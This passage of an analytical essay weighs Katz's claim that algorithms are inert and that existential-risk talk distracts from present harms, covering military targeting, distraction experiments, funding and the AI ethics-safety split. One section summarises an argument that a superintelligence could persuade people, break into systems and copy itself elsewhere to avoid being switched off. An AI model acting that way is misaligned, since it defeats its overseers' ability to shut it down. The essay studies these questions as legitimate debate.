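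Test designers have begun to admit the problem. Guo and colleagues caution that agreement within a narrow group of annotators is not evidence of "a universal inference", and they treat their scores for inferring mental states as a measure of agreement with those annotators. Katz's point has limits, though. Claude also checked the main results about 3SUM in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, and Lean's answer does not depend on where it is run.

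### Can computers always be unplugged?

Katz told DigiLabour that algorithms are "inert" and that computers "can always be unplugged". He was talking about prisons and biased software, not superintelligence. He argued that an algorithm can't leave the computer and lock someone up, so people should look at the courts and prisons that use it. The preprint has a shorter version: "algorithms don't do things in the world, people do".

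That is still true of prisons, but "inert" no longer describes all software. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request, as Fortune reported in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (December 2026). The user chose to connect the accounts and OpenAI chose to sell the service, so Katz can still hold both responsible. But the software now takes some of the steps that a person used to take, and disconnecting it does not undo an email it has already sent.

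Others have used the off switch as an argument against existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Eric Schmidt, who as chairman of Google's parent company suggested in 2016 that people would notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. In the fuller version of the argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, given it access to weapons and failed to shut it down, and people could prevent the disaster by stepping in at any of these checkpoints.

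Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, reply that the later checkpoints are unreliable. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer systems and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to switch it off. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage. They assume that a superintelligence already exists, so their reply can't show that anyone will build one, but it does show that people couldn't rely on being able to switch one off.

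The checkpoint before anyone builds such a machine is more promising. Swoboda and colleagues think it requires developers to recognize a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate to avoid building it. They note that no AI laboratory joined the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Katz should welcome this part of the reply, because it attributes the problem to companies and their incentives.

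Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument close to Katz's claim that people, not algorithms, do things. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings, so society should work on those failings and needn't devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover. They answer that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Deciding which failings matter most may require studying those same takeover scenarios.

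### The school in Minab

Katz's view of responsibility looks strongest in war. He told Sirvent that the idea of autonomous AI lets pundits describe warfare as nearly "automated" and therefore beyond political control. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran in February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets there in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

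According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If those reports are right, people made the decisions that mattered when they used old information, disregarded the warnings and chose how far to trust the software. Investigators who looked only for a software error would miss most of these decisions.

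The software is still part of the explanation, because it helped make possible the pace that commanders chose. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, which leaves officers less time to notice that a building is a school.

The companies involved can also defend themselves with the principle that people are responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (June 2026). Katz would not accept this defense, having counted the firms that build and profit from prison software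 among the institutions responsible for its harm.

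## The claim of distraction and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

Katz wants people to look past software to the commanders, courts and companies that use it, and he thinks talk about AI makes this harder. In the preprint, he recounts that Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed big data as a means of surveillance in which governments and technology companies colluded. After companies and universities renamed the work AI, he writes, journalists and experts turned to superhuman machines, and this "confusion about wild futures" drew attention away from surveillance and manipulation. He was more cautious in a later interview with DigiLabour, saying that the turn to AI "temporarily distracted" people from the criticism.

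Unlike Katz, most people who call existential risk a distraction mean that fear of extinction crowds out concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, quotes its advice to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Katz thinks concern about bias can be a distraction too. His example in the preprint is software that scores defendants' risk in several American states and has systematically given African Americans higher scores. Researchers can measure that bias and companies can try to remove it, but a corrected score would not change the incentives that make the prison system grow. It would also leave in place the housing, immigration and child welfare policies that together expose some groups to more policing, a point Katz takes from the legal scholar Kimberlé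 Crenshaw. He argues that anyone who asks for an "unbiased" AI judge assumes the harm happens at one decision in an otherwise fine system.

Evidence that people still worry about biased software therefore counts against the common claim but not against Katz's, which is about how closely the press, the public and officials watched companies and states after 2013. Katz counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "big data" in a news database, and he could have tested part of his claim by counting "surveillance" too. A fall in that count would not have been enough to establish the claim, because interest in most scandals fades anyway.

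Later events during the AI boom don't suggest a lasting loss of scrutiny. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and the European Union adopted its main data protection law in 2016. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress about the harvesting of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Scrutiny might have been even stronger without the boom, but Katz offers no evidence of that.

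### What alarming headlines do to opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides a better test of the common claim. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

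In the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly.

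One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and would be about equally serious if they happened.

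Some people who worry about existential risk consider the matter settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study and concludes that "the claim simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because participants read only a handful of headlines, while the public has heard about killer robots for years. Participants could also rate every risk highly without giving anything up, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future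 Scenarios*.

Extinction may not even hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They find that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Neither study tests Katz's version of the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi count worry about biased AI as a sign that people still pay attention to real harms, while Katz would count some of that worry as distraction. Researchers testing his claim would have people read about superhuman machines and then ask them about government spying or prison spending.

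### Do companies and politicians change the subject?

Swoboda and colleagues examine the common argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. In their reconstruction, such talk distracts people in four ways: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

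Swoboda and colleagues find the causal step in the argument weakest. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion after 2022, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of AI. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. They also doubt that frightening people is a safe way to avoid regulation, since frightened people may demand more of it.

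Their evidence on politicians comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious stake in the answer. His co-authors work at universities and other academic institutions in Belgium, Poland and the Netherlands. Readers can check the reasoning for themselves, but the institute's stake is a reason for some suspicion about the choice of examples. A few California bills show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more politicians would have done without that talk.

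### Laws, money and local opposition

Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Swoboda and colleagues see it as evidence of attention to present harms because it covers bias, fraud and job losses. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, cites it as an example of distraction. He acknowledges that the order mentions civil rights and labor, but observes that its most forceful obligations fell on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government.

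O'Sullivan's measure is better, because a duty to report matters more than a mention, but it doesn't establish distraction. Officials can identify the few companies that train enormous models more easily than the thousands of employers that use scheduling software, and this alone might explain the difference. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, also argue that fear of existential risk shapes policy. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a 2023 speech. They also cite the California bill, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped draft, but the bill is a poor example of influence because Newsom vetoed it. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda to Washington, which is odd,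 because he has publicly ridiculed the fear that AI will kill everyone.

A committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Whether AI safety diverts money from present harms is harder to judge. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, say that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. That gives one donor a great deal of influence. But the spending is evidence of distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and a donor worried about extinction might have spent it on pandemics instead.

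In academic research, at least, AI safety has not displaced AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,959 as purely about ethics, 2,874 as purely about safety and 609 as mixed. These figures cover published papers, not salaries or influence, and leave out much of what companies and independent safety groups produce.

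People have also shown that they can still care about present harms. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a proposed large data center, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use.

After several years of loud warnings about extinction, people still organized against AI's local harms. Their campaign was close in spirit to Katz's refusal because they wanted to stop the project, not improve it. But a data center is a large building that affects electricity bills, so it is much harder to overlook than a police database. One city's decision is therefore little evidence of whether people have stopped noticing police databases.

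### Carceral-positive logic

Katz's harshest criticism is of people who study AI's present harms. He told DigiLabour that much of their work follows a "carceral-positive logic", which leaves the system of police and prisons unchallenged and makes it look progressive. He distinguishes this from open support for harsh policing, such as Donald Trump's calls for "law and order".

Katz's main example is less biased facial recognition. A company learns that its software makes more mistakes on Black faces, so it collects more pictures of Black people and the mistakes become rarer. The company can call this social justice, but the police now have a better tool for identifying the people they already arrest most. Katz says that Google preyed on homeless Black people in Atlanta to collect such data, and that a company whose software the Israeli government uses to track Palestinians has made a similar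 argument for its products. He says the harm doesn't depend on what the researchers intended.

Katz also criticizes AI Now and Data & Society, two New York research institutes that study the social effects of technology. He calls such centers "basically corporate constructions", sponsored by the industry they are supposed to criticize. He objects that they ask for more data and for experts to audit it, which creates work for experts and leaves prisons as they are. The preprint lists Katz as affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which helped run a large philanthropic program on AI ethics from 2017. This affiliation doesn't refute his criticism and may have informed it.

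Katz also sees the experts' changes of subject as a pattern of adaptation by one industry. The experts first promised that AI would free people from labor and make everyone rich. They turned next to ethics, with puzzles about self-driving cars, and then to racial and gender bias. As protests against prisons grew, they began to talk about "power", and some adopted the word "abolition".

The facial recognition example is partly persuasive, because a more accurate system can do more harm when misused. But research on bias can lead people to get rid of a system as well as repair it, and it has helped the campaigns for bans that Katz supports. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's facial recognition software and found that it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. The ACLU used the result to argue against police use of the technology, and it backed San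 Francisco's ban the following year.

AI Now can also point to its 2019 report, in which it called on governments and businesses to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. Katz could answer that this would allow its use to resume once those conditions were met. He makes a similar complaint about the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that, he says, still refuses to support a ban on private uses.

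The theory of adaptation has a weakness, though. If experts who defend facial recognition serve the industry, and experts who turn against it are adapting, nothing they do could count in their favor. Katz needs a way to tell a real change of mind from a cosmetic one. His own complaints suggest asking whether a proposal would take money or powers away from police and prisons. A citywide ban on police facial recognition would pass this test, unlike a more accurate camera.

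### Katz among the critics of AI safety

Many people in AI ethics make the common version of the distraction claim. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, has argued that alarm about superintelligence distracts from the power of the companies that build AI. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote a 2018 study of errors in face-analysis software, regards the alarm as a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI. She and Émile Torres have traced the alarm to the TESCREAL movements. Katz has the same opponent as these critics but different goals.

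O'Sullivan writes that debate about extinction draws attention away from warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm, and from content moderators who watch scenes of abuse for low pay. Katz would agree with much of this, but O'Sullivan then proposes audits for bias, public or cooperative ownership of computing power, and citizens' assemblies with authority over predictive policing. He says people need not "renounce technology altogether". For Katz, most of these proposals would keep AI in place under better management, although an assembly could vote for a ban.

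Other critics share Katz's contempt for the culture around AI safety but, unlike Katz, find its central fear reasonable and want to stop AI development because of it. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of AI doom, for hoping that a controllable superintelligence will produce a "posthuman" species to replace humanity. But the essay agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and it calls for a permanent ban.

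*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* is closer to Katz because it faults both camps. It argues that neither talk of utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do to people in the global South.

### Could the two camps merge?

Some researchers think the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is largely a misunderstanding. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the two camps as stereotypes that many people don't fit well. They find a real disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control and trace many of the other disputes to it. But people in both camps tend to distrust technology companies, want stronger regulation and worry that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

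Bristow and colleagues also concede to the critics that talk of existential risk makes a company's products sound powerful, which helps it attract investors and staff. Such talk also lets the company call for regulation of future systems while avoiding regulation of the ones it sells. They report that some people in AI ethics want safety researchers to admit that this talk benefits companies, whether or not the risk is real.

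Roytburg and Miller accept that the split exists and want to close it. They call it a "schism" and found that 83.1 percent of co-author links joined people in the same category. Their own figures make the split look less severe. The network covers authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of them had work that touched on both fields. The 83.1 percent figure is also higher than the one for safety researchers (73.5 percent) or ethics researchers (68.2 percent), probably because it includes links between these mixed authors.

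Loi and colleagues are more doubtful about a reconciliation. They say the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but not while one side follows longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Once possible future people are counted, hardly any present injustice could outweigh a reduction in extinction risk. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. It would save 80 million lives on average if only the 8 billion people now alive count, and about 10 billion more if a trillion possible future people count as well.

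This is a fair objection to people who reason that way, but many who fear extinction don't need the trillion to make their case. Eighty million lives is reason enough to take a risk seriously, and that figure can still be weighed against other priorities. The argument also depends on the one percent, which Loi and colleagues rightly say comes from judgment rather than observed frequencies.

Katz would object to a merger on different grounds, because he thinks both camps start from the same mistake. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, a shared test that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to get around its safeguards and also treated different groups fairly. A prison's facial recognition system could meet both standards by being hard to tamper with and recognizing every prisoner equally well, and the prison could then cite the approval of both camps. Katz would also see joint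 conferences and research programs as more of the partnerships among universities, companies and governments that he blames for AI's revival.

Katz doesn't demand purity, however. He quotes the prison abolitionist Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who tells activists to stop looking for "a pure form of doing things". He also says that nearly everyone in nonprofit organizations is complicit to some degree. By that standard, people who share his views could join either camp in a campaign against a particular weapon or police system, as long as they didn't have to help make the next one safer or fairer.
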